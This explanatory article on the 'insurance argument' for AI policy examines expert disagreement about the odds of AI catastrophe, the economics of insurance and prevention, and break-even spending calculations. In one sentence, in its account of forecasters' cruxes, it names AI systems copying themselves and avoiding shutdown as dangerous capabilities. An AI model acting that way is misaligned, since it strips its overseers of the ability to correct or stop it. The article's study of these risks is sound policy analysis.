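# The insurance argument for AI policy: acting together while disagreeing about the odds of disaster

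## The disagreement about AI risk and the argument for acting anyway

According to the insurance argument, people who disagree strongly about the chance of an artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophe can still support the same protective policies, meaning measures that a society takes before any disaster to make it less likely or less harmful. The name comes from a comparison with fire insurance. Two neighbours may have quite different views on how likely a fire is and still both insure their houses.

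Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Well-informed people disagree, by very large factors, about the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. The loss, if the catastrophe came, would be enormous.
3. Some protective policies cost little beside that loss.
4. Therefore people with very different probabilities should back those policies.

Few people dispute the second premise. The third is more demanding than it looks, because a policy's low price matters only if the policy works and doesn't do comparable damage elsewhere.

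Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has made the argument several times. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), he granted that experts may disagree on the probabilities, but argued that some risks, such as human extinction, would be so catastrophic that they still need special attention, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". He made the same case to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony available on openparliament.ca, saying that nobody can predict the future and researchers disagree about the scenarios, so governments should invest in seeing further ahead and in avoiding the catastrophic cases.

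Bengio belongs to the worried side. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him speaking in 2023 of a 20% probability of catastrophe. The argument also has support among sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a forecaster, classed as a sceptic by the study's organisers, who saw "no difference in the policy response" between a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying and a 25% chance, since both were far too high. That claim is stronger than the four steps support, because they lead to the conclusion that both people should back certain policies but leave open whether both should want equally much done.

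### How far apart the estimates are

P(doom) is the field's informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people with the same P(doom) may therefore be worried about different things.

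In 2023, AI researchers in one of the largest surveys of their field estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but a minority of very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined these data and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

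Newer panels have asked narrower questions. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, polled its standing panel of AI experts on the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Two experts could therefore agree about the danger of each scenario and still report very different overall numbers because they expect different rates of progress.

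Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. The bar for "catastrophic" was much lower than extinction. More than a million deaths would count, and so would a loss of more than $100 billion. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their ratings, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains. The experts did this over three rounds in late 2025.

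The usual division between camps seems to weaken when the question is about less extreme disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel for the probability that, by 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions) 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters have tended to be the sceptics about extinction, so a low P(doom) evidently does not imply a low estimate of serious harm.

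Estimates from well-known individuals vary even more. Scribner lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk at around 20%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field and a prominent sceptic, declines to give a number but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In September 2026 a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, calls every such figure a wild guess, and some critics go further and deny that these probabilities have any sound basis.

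Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey of researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap between the audience and the researchers to self-selection. That is surely right, because people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not a representative sample. AI systems can't settle the disagreement either. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with nine in ten models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing their training data, including published expert polls, and so give an impression of consensus that does not exist among people.

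### Eight weeks of argument

Large disagreements sometimes persist because the two sides have never listened to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tested that possibility in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The study followed a 2022 forecasting tournament, presented in the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, in which experts and superforecasters differed widely on the major risks to humanity.

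The organisers recruited 22 people. They found the eleven members of the "concerned" group, all domain experts, through the effective altruism community, which has a strong interest in such risks, and through staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The "sceptical" group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their task was to find cruxes, defined in this study as questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would most change each side's view of the long-term danger.

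The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse so deep that the world's population or economy stays tiny for a million years.

| Median forecast of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

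The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Little of this modest narrowing came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Little of the dispute depended on anything the participants expected to observe soon. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the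 answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The two groups were divided by more basic assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived. The concerned also gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Yet the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups were much closer on whether AI would eventually do grave harm than on whether it would cause human extinction this century. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years,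 including steep falls in population or well-being, the median estimate was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics.

Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed cannot represent everyone with a view on AI. Their forecasts are also more than three years old, and AI has changed greatly since. Still, capable people worked on this disagreement for weeks, in good faith and with help, and it barely narrowed. That is the finding that matters here, and it does not depend on the particular numbers. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) appeared in *Risk Analysis* with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration.

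Governments cannot postpone their decisions until forecasters agree, because leaving AI alone is itself a policy, and it suits the people with the lowest estimates. Waiting for the cruxes to resolve in 2030 would also use time that may be scarce. Bengio notes that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. An argument is therefore appealing if it lets the sceptic, at 0.12%, and the concerned expert, at 20%, discuss what to do without either changing their estimate.

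There are some signs that this can happen. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* give sharply opposed accounts of where AI is heading, but the two teams have published a joint essay on their common ground. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The median estimate in 2023 was 5%, so the survey could mean that many researchers with modest estimates want strong measures, but it could equally mean that their estimates have gone up.

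### Credence, expected value and utility

People who disagree about the odds of a disaster can still make the same choice, for reasons that can be explained with terms from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, which measures their confidence in it. An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

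Suppose a trader at an outdoor market thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. Rain would ruin £400 worth of goods, and hiring a tent that keeps everything dry costs £50. Without the tent, the trader's expected loss is 20% of £400, or £80. Hiring the tent is the better choice because £50 is less than £80, even though the trader probably won't need it.

Utility, the third term, measures how much an outcome matters to the person concerned, which may not be proportional to the money involved. If the £400 was next month's rent, losing it may be far more than eight times as bad as losing £50, and the case for the tent is then stronger than the sums in pounds suggest. Decision theorists therefore usually calculate expected utility. They have little alternative when a catastrophe might end human life, because no market puts a price on human extinction.

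One way to apply this to AI is to pool everyone's credences. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, proposed multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by its harm and averaging the product over the probabilities experts give in a poll. For a fixed harm, this amounts to using the mean of the poll, which in the 2023 survey was 16.2%, three times the median. The method may suit an official who has no view and trusts the experts, but it is no use to someone who has thought about the matter, arrived at 1% and regards the high answers as mistakes. The insurance argument requires less, because each person uses their own credence.

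Suppose an optimist puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% and a pessimist puts it at 30%. These figures are realistic. When forecasters in the 2023 collaboration estimated the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, the median was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned group. Suppose also that both agree the catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000 units, in whatever measure of utility they share, and that a certain policy would reduce its probability by a tenth. The policy's protection is then worth 10 units to the optimist, for whom the probability falls from 1% to 0.9%, and 300 units to the pessimist, for whom it falls from 30% to 27%. If the policy's drawbacks amount to a loss of 5 units, both should vote for it, although the pessimist values its protection thirty times as highly.

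The argument takes from insurance only the reasoning of the buyer, who accepts a small, certain cost because of a large loss that will probably never come. Most of the policies under discussion are closer to a smoke alarm than to an insurance contract. Fire insurance pays a householder after the fire, but nobody would be left to collect after human extinction.

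## Why people buy insurance, and how preventing a loss differs

People who buy fire insurance lose money on average, because their premiums pay for the insurer's staff and offices as well as claims. Economists say that sensible people buy it anyway because they are risk averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff.

Take an owner with $400,000 in total, $300,000 of it in a house, who sees a 0.5% chance that fire will destroy the house this year. The expected loss is 0.5% of $300,000, or $1,500. How much more than that the owner would pay depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. A common assumption is that utility equals the natural logarithm of wealth. A dollar then matters four times as much to someone with $100,000, which is what the fire would leave, as to someone with $400,000. The highest premium the owner would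 accept, P, is the one that makes being insured exactly as good as being uninsured:

ln(400,000 − P) = 0.995 × ln(400,000) + 0.005 × ln(100,000)

This gives a P of about $2,760, nearly twice the expected loss.

An insurer can charge less than that and still make a profit. If it covers 10,000 such houses and the 0.5% is right, it pays out about $15 million a year for 50 fires, or $1,500 per insured house. A premium of $2,000 leaves it $5 million for expenses and profit, and every owner still prefers to be insured. This works because fires strike only a few houses at a time. As Spence and Zeckhauser explain in *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action*, an insurance contract transfers resources from the people who turn out to be lucky to those who turn out to be less fortunate.

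Suppose a neighbour with the same wealth and the same kind of house puts the chance of fire at only 0.1%. The neighbour's expected loss is $300, and the most they would pay for insurance is about $550. Both households buy insurance if it costs $500, as the insurance argument supposes, but only the first buys it at $2,000. Both buy as long as the price is below what the less worried household would pay. Someone who cared only about average payoffs would need to think a fire 0.67% likely before paying $2,000, whereas an owner with logarithmic utility would need to think it only 0.36% likely. Risk aversion lowers the probability at which insurance is worth buying, but the probability still matters.

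### Paying for a loss, shrinking it and preventing it

Economists have distinguished three ways of dealing with a possible loss since a 1972 article by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, whose influence Peter (2024) traces in *The economics of self-protection*. Market insurance is the familiar contract that pays out after a loss. Self-insurance is spending that makes the loss smaller if it happens, and self-protection is spending that makes it less likely to happen. A homeowner who replaces old wiring is buying self-protection. A smoke alarm is self-insurance, because the fire has already started when it rings. (Companies often use "self-insurance" for setting aside their own money to cover losses, which is a different thing.)

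Most AI policy is self-protection, which makes a disaster less likely, or self-insurance, which limits the damage if one happens. Self-protection includes testing models for dangerous abilities before release and guarding them against theft. Self-insurance includes vaccine stockpiles and backup controls for power grids.

Market insurance can do little about the worst cases. Gabriel Weil, a law professor interviewed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, calls some harms "practically non-compensable". These include extinction and any disaster that leaves no working courts. Even if the courts survived, the damages could exceed what insurers will cover. Weil believes insurance policies top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules, so a policy of that size would cover roughly 1,000 deaths.

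Weil proposes making AI companies pay for catastrophes they risked but did not cause. If a system did limited harm in a way that could have gone much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the worse outcomes. In Weil's example, a company's decision carried a 0.01% risk of a million deaths and a 0.0001% risk of human extinction. The expected toll is 100 deaths from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second, assuming a world population of eight billion people.

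A jury would have to put a number on the second risk, which is hard because experts disagree about it. Weil replies that juries can be imprecise as long as they don't err systematically in one direction, and that the way a system failed would be some evidence of what its makers should have known. Avoiding systematic error is demanding, though, because jurors who shared the sceptics' median estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study would probably award far less than jurors who shared the concerned group's.

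### When caution counts against prevention

More risk-averse people pay more for insurance, but they don't always spend more on preventing a loss. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed that they spend more on self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but not always on self-protection, which reduces its probability. The result was published as a short note in 1985 and became one of the most cited papers on the subject.

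Suppose someone has wealth of 100, may lose 50 of it, and can pay 5 to cut the chance of the loss by ten percentage points. On average the measure saves 10% of 50, or 5, which equals its cost, so a person who cared only about average wealth would be indifferent. Suppose instead that the person is somewhat risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of wealth.

| Chance of the loss | Expected utility without the measure | Expected utility with it | Decision |
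|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 20% to 10% | 9.41 | 9.44 | Accept |
| Falls from 90% to 80% | 7.36 | 7.32 | Refuse |

With these numbers, the person accepts at any starting risk below about 46% and refuses above it, because the 5 is gone whether or not the loss happens. Someone who starts at 90% will probably suffer the loss despite the measure, and will then have 45 left instead of 50, just when money matters most to them. Insurance doesn't have this drawback because it pays out when the buyer is poor. Ehrlich and Becker had already noticed this difference, observing that self-protection lowers income equally in every outcome and leaves the size of the loss unchanged.

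In a second example, from Peter, a person with 200 faces a 65% chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to reduce that chance to 35%. Paying changes neither the person's average wealth nor its variance, the usual measure of how spread out the outcomes are. But it lowers the worst outcome from 100 to 70. Anyone averse to downside risk, meaning they particularly dislike gambles whose bad outcomes are unusually bad, will decline to pay.

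Bruno Jullien and colleagues showed in 1999 that more risk-averse people spend more on self-protection, as intuition suggests, if the chance of the loss is small enough to begin with. How small it must be depends on the preferences of the people being compared, and Peter warns that it is far from obvious how to test the result with real data. Economists have also proved that for any two people, there is one preventive measure on which the first would spend more and another on which the second would, so there may be no general answer to who is more cautious.

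This is mostly reassuring for AI policy. In the square-root example, the pessimist at 30% and the optimist at 1% are both on the accepting side of the line, with the optimist further from it. Risk aversion would count against prevention mainly for people who think a survivable disaster is more likely than not. However, two details of AI policy complicate this conclusion.

Many of the proposed measures are unproven, and the link between risk aversion and self-protection becomes even less certain when the protection may fail, since buyers could end up with both the loss and the bill. The examples also assume that the cost and the loss fall in the same period, but Peter describes models in which people pay today to prevent a loss tomorrow. Paying today does not make tomorrow's worst outcome any worse, which removes the reason for refusing. Government spending on safety research fits these newer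 models fairly well. A rule that slowed economic growth for decades would fit the older single-period model better, because a disaster that came anyway would hit a poorer society.

### When the loss is death

The person in the table who refused was worried about being short of money after the loss, but that worry doesn't apply when the loss is their own death. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, called the consequence the "dead-anyway" effect. People at high risk of death will pay more for a given reduction in the risk, because they probably wouldn't live to enjoy the money if they kept it.

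The square-root example shows how much difference this makes. Keep the wealth of 100, but let the loss be death, with a utility of zero however much money is left over. The most the person would pay to cut the risk from 20% to 10% is the m that solves

0.9 × √(100 − m) = 0.8 × √100

which is about 21. To cut the risk from 90% to 80%, the same person would pay up to 75. When the loss was only money, the corresponding limits were about 5.5 and 4.3, so the order has reversed.

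In a well-known thought experiment about Russian roulette, most people value removing one of four bullets from a six-chamber gun less than removing the only bullet from a six-chamber gun that holds one. Both choices reduce the chance of death by one in six. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that a rational player should pay more in the first case, because the chance of dying is still one half after the bullet is removed.

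An opposing effect, called the "high-payment" effect, applies when a few people carry a risk and must pay to reduce it themselves. Each payment makes them poorer, so the next dollar is harder to give up. A community near a toxic waste dump might together spend $1 million to remove a one in ten chance that one of its members dies, but hardly any individual would spend that much to remove the same risk if they faced all of it alone.

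According to *Willingness to Pay*, someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure, but a government that spent public money on the same scale would be taking it from people who will mostly survive and have other uses for it. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore want officials to remove the dead-anyway effect from people's willingness to pay before using it as a guide.

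That correction seems wrong for human extinction, because there would be no survivors for whom the government should have saved the money. The absence of survivors also answers an objection to the original theory. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that the theory assumes people cannot buy life insurance or annuities, which would let them move money between the outcomes in which they live and die. That assumption is doubtful for an individual but true for humanity as a whole, because no other party to the contract would survive.

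The dead-anyway effect explains little of the difference between what the optimist and the pessimist would pay, though. If both have wealth of 100 and square-root utility, the optimist would pay up to 2.0 and the pessimist up to 2.8 for a policy that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If the policy instead removes a tenth of the risk each believes in, the optimist would pay 0.2 and the pessimist about 8. Nearly all of that forty-fold difference comes from the pessimist's belief that there is thirty times as much risk to remove. The economist Charles Jones also uses trade-offs between money and survival to estimate how much spending on AI risk is justified.

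### What insurers do when they cannot estimate the odds

A householder can buy insurance on a rough guess, but an insurer needs some idea of how often losses will occur and how large they will be before it can set a price. Many insurers cannot estimate this for AI, and they are trying to avoid covering the risk. More than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank. State regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions by April.

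Insurers commonly use nine criteria to judge whether they can cover a new kind of risk, and generative AI fails three of them outright. Nobody can say how large a loss could be or how often losses will happen, and insurers can't see which models their customers run or how carefully they manage them. CSIS adds that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once, a risk that an insurer of 10,000 separate houses doesn't face. A few firms sell cover for AI. Munich Re, for instance, insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. But these specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

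The leading AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing, warning that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Anthropic also warned that all insurers together might not have enough money or know-how to insure against such harm (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

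Companies about to sell shares list every danger that investors might later sue over, so the warning in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence of the limits of insurance, which Anthropic has already run into. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's policies did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The disasters described in the filing would be much larger.

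All this gives the insurance argument less support than its name suggests. Many insurers have refused to cover risks whose odds they cannot estimate. An insurer that refuses a risk leaves it with someone else, but a government cannot do the same, because its citizens bear the risk of an AI disaster whether or not it acts.

Terrorism once looked just as uninsurable. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion, many of them limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme under which the federal government pays most of the losses above a high threshold. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying one part of that programme, its annual data call.

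Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack, and all but the smallest insurers in the programme must estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash and assumptions about how quickly the cloud service recovers. The insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and disability claims, and how they and the government would split the total. Losses in a past scenario involving nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

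The exercise suits a field in which people disagree about probabilities, because it doesn't use them. Insurers estimate how large the loss would be if the attack happened, which an optimist and a pessimist could do together. Without probabilities, however, the exercise cannot produce a premium or settle how much to spend on prevention. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters, but it is hard to see how it could do so without estimates of likelihood. They are more cautious about scale, conceding that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off others, and they recommend the exercise as an experiment.

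Insurers have sometimes been good at estimating the odds of rare disasters too. In the early decades of nuclear power, they estimated about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. The insurers had the right order of magnitude, according to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, and one success does not prove a general talent. The case is still striking because the estimates differed by a factor of 50, and the insurers, who would have to pay for accidents, were closer.

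### Whether insurance makes people careless

An insured company has less reason to avoid accidents because its insurer will pay for them. Economists call this moral hazard. It could make insurance for AI developers harmful, since the developers are best placed to prevent a disaster.

According to Ehrlich and Becker, customers cut back on self-protection when the insurer cannot see how careful they are and so charges them all the same price. If the insurer can see this and sets its prices accordingly, careful customers get a discount. Their article, excerpted on Healthcare Economist, makes this point about insurance in general. It is discouraging for AI, because whether insurers can see what customers are doing is one of the three tests that AI fails.

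Supporters of AI insurance reply that insurers can enforce safety. They can refuse to cover reckless companies, inspect the others, make customers pay part of each loss and reject claims from those who broke the rules. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged building in brick, and car insurers later paid for crash-test ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that such efforts can outweigh moral hazard where companies were taking too little care before they were insured. That is plausible for AI developers, because they are racing one another for market share and because a company that causes more damage than it can pay for goes bankrupt, leaving its victims to bear the remaining losses.

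Insurers have also failed at times. Some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had been attacked, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This protected the insurer's money, but the company learned nothing from the investigation. Trout accepts that insurers will need legal support, such as rules requiring companies to disclose incidents.

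The proposed reforms are meant to give insurers a reason to care about AI developers' safety and the means to check it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends making liability insurance compulsory for AI developers, as nearly every US state does for car owners. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani and two co-authors, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it covers, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Each company would then have money at stake in its rivals' behaviour. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

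Under any such arrangement, insurers and investors lose no more once the harm exceeds the amount they have at stake. An insurer whose liability ends at $10 billion loses the same sum in a $10 billion accident as in one a hundred times larger. Investors in a catastrophe bond have no financial reason to demand a higher return for the risk of extinction, because extinction would kill them too. Insurers could still reduce the largest risks where the same precautions prevent both moderate and extreme disasters, as better security against the theft of models might. But they have no reason to pay for precautions that matter only in the extreme case.

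## How likely a disaster must be before a policy is worth its cost

Governments have to decide whether to pay for the precautions against extreme disasters that private insurers won't fund. Each precaution has a break-even probability, which is how likely a government must think disaster is before the precaution is worth its cost.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a policy costs C and removes a share e of the risk of a loss L. Someone with credence p in the disaster expects the policy to lower its probability by e × p, which is worth e × p × L. That exceeds the cost when

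p > C / (e × L)

The policy that both the optimist and the pessimist voted for earlier has a break-even probability of 5 / (0.1 × 10,000), or 0.5%. Both of them think a disaster is more likely than that.

Doing the same calculation in money requires a dollar value for L. American regulators value a life at $10 million, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save an average of one life. American output is about $86,000 per person a year, according to Gilson (2026), so spending 1% of it for ten years would cost each person $8,600. If that spending removed a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone, the break-even probability would be 8,600 / (0.1 × 10,000,000), or just under 0.9%. The optimist values the protection at $10,000, slightly more than it costs, and so narrowly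 accepts, while the pessimist values it at $300,000.

| Policy, over ten years | Break-even probability | Optimist (1%) | Pessimist (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of output, removes a tenth of the risk | 0.9% | Accept | Accept |
| 5% of output, removes a tenth | 4.3% | Refuse | Accept |
| 1% of output, removes a hundredth | 8.6% | Refuse | Accept |
| 5% of output, removes a hundredth | 43% | Refuse | Refuse |

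Two people will agree on a policy if their estimates of the risk fall on the same side of its break-even point, however far apart those estimates are. Someone at 1% and someone at 99% would both accept the policy in the top row, while someone at 0.8% would refuse it. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study would also refuse it, as their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe ended at 0.12%. At that probability, removing a tenth of the risk is worth $1,200 a head, which would still justify spending about 0.14% of output for ten years, or more than $40 billion a year for the United States.

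The p in the formula has to be the probability of a disaster that the policy could still prevent. If the optimist's 1% covers the whole century and the spending protects people only for the ten years it lasts, the relevant figure may be nearer 0.1%, and the optimist should reject the policy. If the spending pays for research that remains useful afterwards, the full 1% applies.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over the century, these come to about 1.85% per decade. They define a catastrophe as killing at least five billion of nine billion people, so the average American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%. They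 conclude that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations do not matter.

Shulman and Thornley add that the estimates need not be accurate, because "it often suffices that the risks exceed some low value". This break-even argument works well for cheap policies but less well for one costing 1% of output. By the same arithmetic, the average American's risk from AI alone is about 0.6% per decade, which is below the 0.9% needed to break even.

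### Disagreement about whether the policy works

A householder who buys fire insurance knows from the contract how much it will pay. With AI policy, people disagree about how much of the risk a policy would remove (e) as well as how likely disaster is (p), and the policy's value depends on the product of the two. Suppose the optimist regards AI safety as ordinary engineering and expects a research programme to remove 30% of the risk, while the pessimist expects it to remove only 1%. Both then value the programme at $30,000 a head, so the thirtyfold gap between their probabilities of disaster has no effect on their decisions.

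The pessimist may also reject a programme that the optimist supports. If the pessimist thinks the programme would remove only one part in 500 of the risk, it is worth $6,000 to them, so they would refuse to pay $8,600. The optimist who expects it to remove a tenth of the risk would pay. Such a case is plausible, since a person may have a high P(doom) precisely because they expect safety research to fail. Someone's P(doom) is therefore a less reliable guide to which policies they will support than it might seem.

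A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) pointed out that many people trying to reduce the risk from AI accuse others in the field of having increased it. If the accusers are right about a policy, nobody can justify it by the risk of disaster, however likely they think disaster is.

### How much to spend

Two people who agree to buy some protection may still want very different amounts. The first dollars usually reduce the risk more than later ones. In a simple model, spending x per person removes a share 1 − exp(−x/k) of the risk, where k measures how expensive protection is. Spending k per person removes 63% of the risk, spending twice as much removes 86%, and no amount removes all of it.

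For someone with credence p, the benefit minus the cost is

p × L × (1 − exp(−x/k)) − x

They should keep spending until the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of protection. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = k × ln(pL/k)

as long as pL is greater than k. If it isn't, even the first dollar is wasted and the best amount is zero.

The optimist's expected loss, pL, is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. The pessimist's is 30% of $10 million, or $3 million. If k is $50,000, the optimist wants to spend about $35,000 per person and the pessimist about $205,000. Spread over ten years, these sums are roughly 4% and 24% of American output. The pessimist thinks disaster is thirty times as likely but wants to spend only about six times as much, because each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before.

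Both would stop reducing the risk at the same level, k/L, which here is 0.5%. The optimist only has to halve the risk to get there, while the pessimist has to divide it by sixty.

The optimist and the pessimist would both rather spend any amount up to about $80,000 per person than nothing. But the optimist would prefer to stop at $35,000, while the pessimist would go up to $205,000. The optimist thinks spending that much would leave each person about $106,000 worse off than having no policy.

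The gap depends heavily on k:

| Cost of protection (k) | Optimist's preferred spending | Pessimist's preferred spending |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $23,000 | $57,000 |
| $50,000 | $35,000 | $205,000 |
| $100,000 | nothing | $340,000 |

The two people want fairly similar budgets when protection is cheap, but when it is expensive the pessimist wants to spend more and the optimist wants to spend nothing. The pessimist's figures are rough, because the $10 million value of a life is estimated from small risks and hardly anyone could pay $3 million to remove a 30% chance of death. But no reasonable adjustment to these figures would make the two budgets equal.

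### Jones's estimate

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) is the best-known attempt to put real numbers into this kind of calculation. It begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its output, mostly because people reduced their economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so perhaps it deserves a comparable effort.

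Jones admits that few people think 4% was the ideal amount, but it passes the break-even test fairly easily. Losing 4% of one year's output costs about $3,400 per person, which is worth paying if it saves 0.034% of the population, or about one life for every nine that the disease took.

A second rough calculation uses the value of a life directly. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's output per person. If the danger lies within the next twenty years, that sum spread over those years would pay for spending about 5% of output a year. Jones then multiplies by the effectiveness of the spending, which requires a model.

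In the model, one representative person stands for the whole population. This person lives through a dangerous period, ten years long in the baseline, and divides their income between consumption and safety. At the end of the period, everyone either dies or goes on to enjoy the rest of their lives. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v, since a remaining life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. The product of the three is 1.8%.

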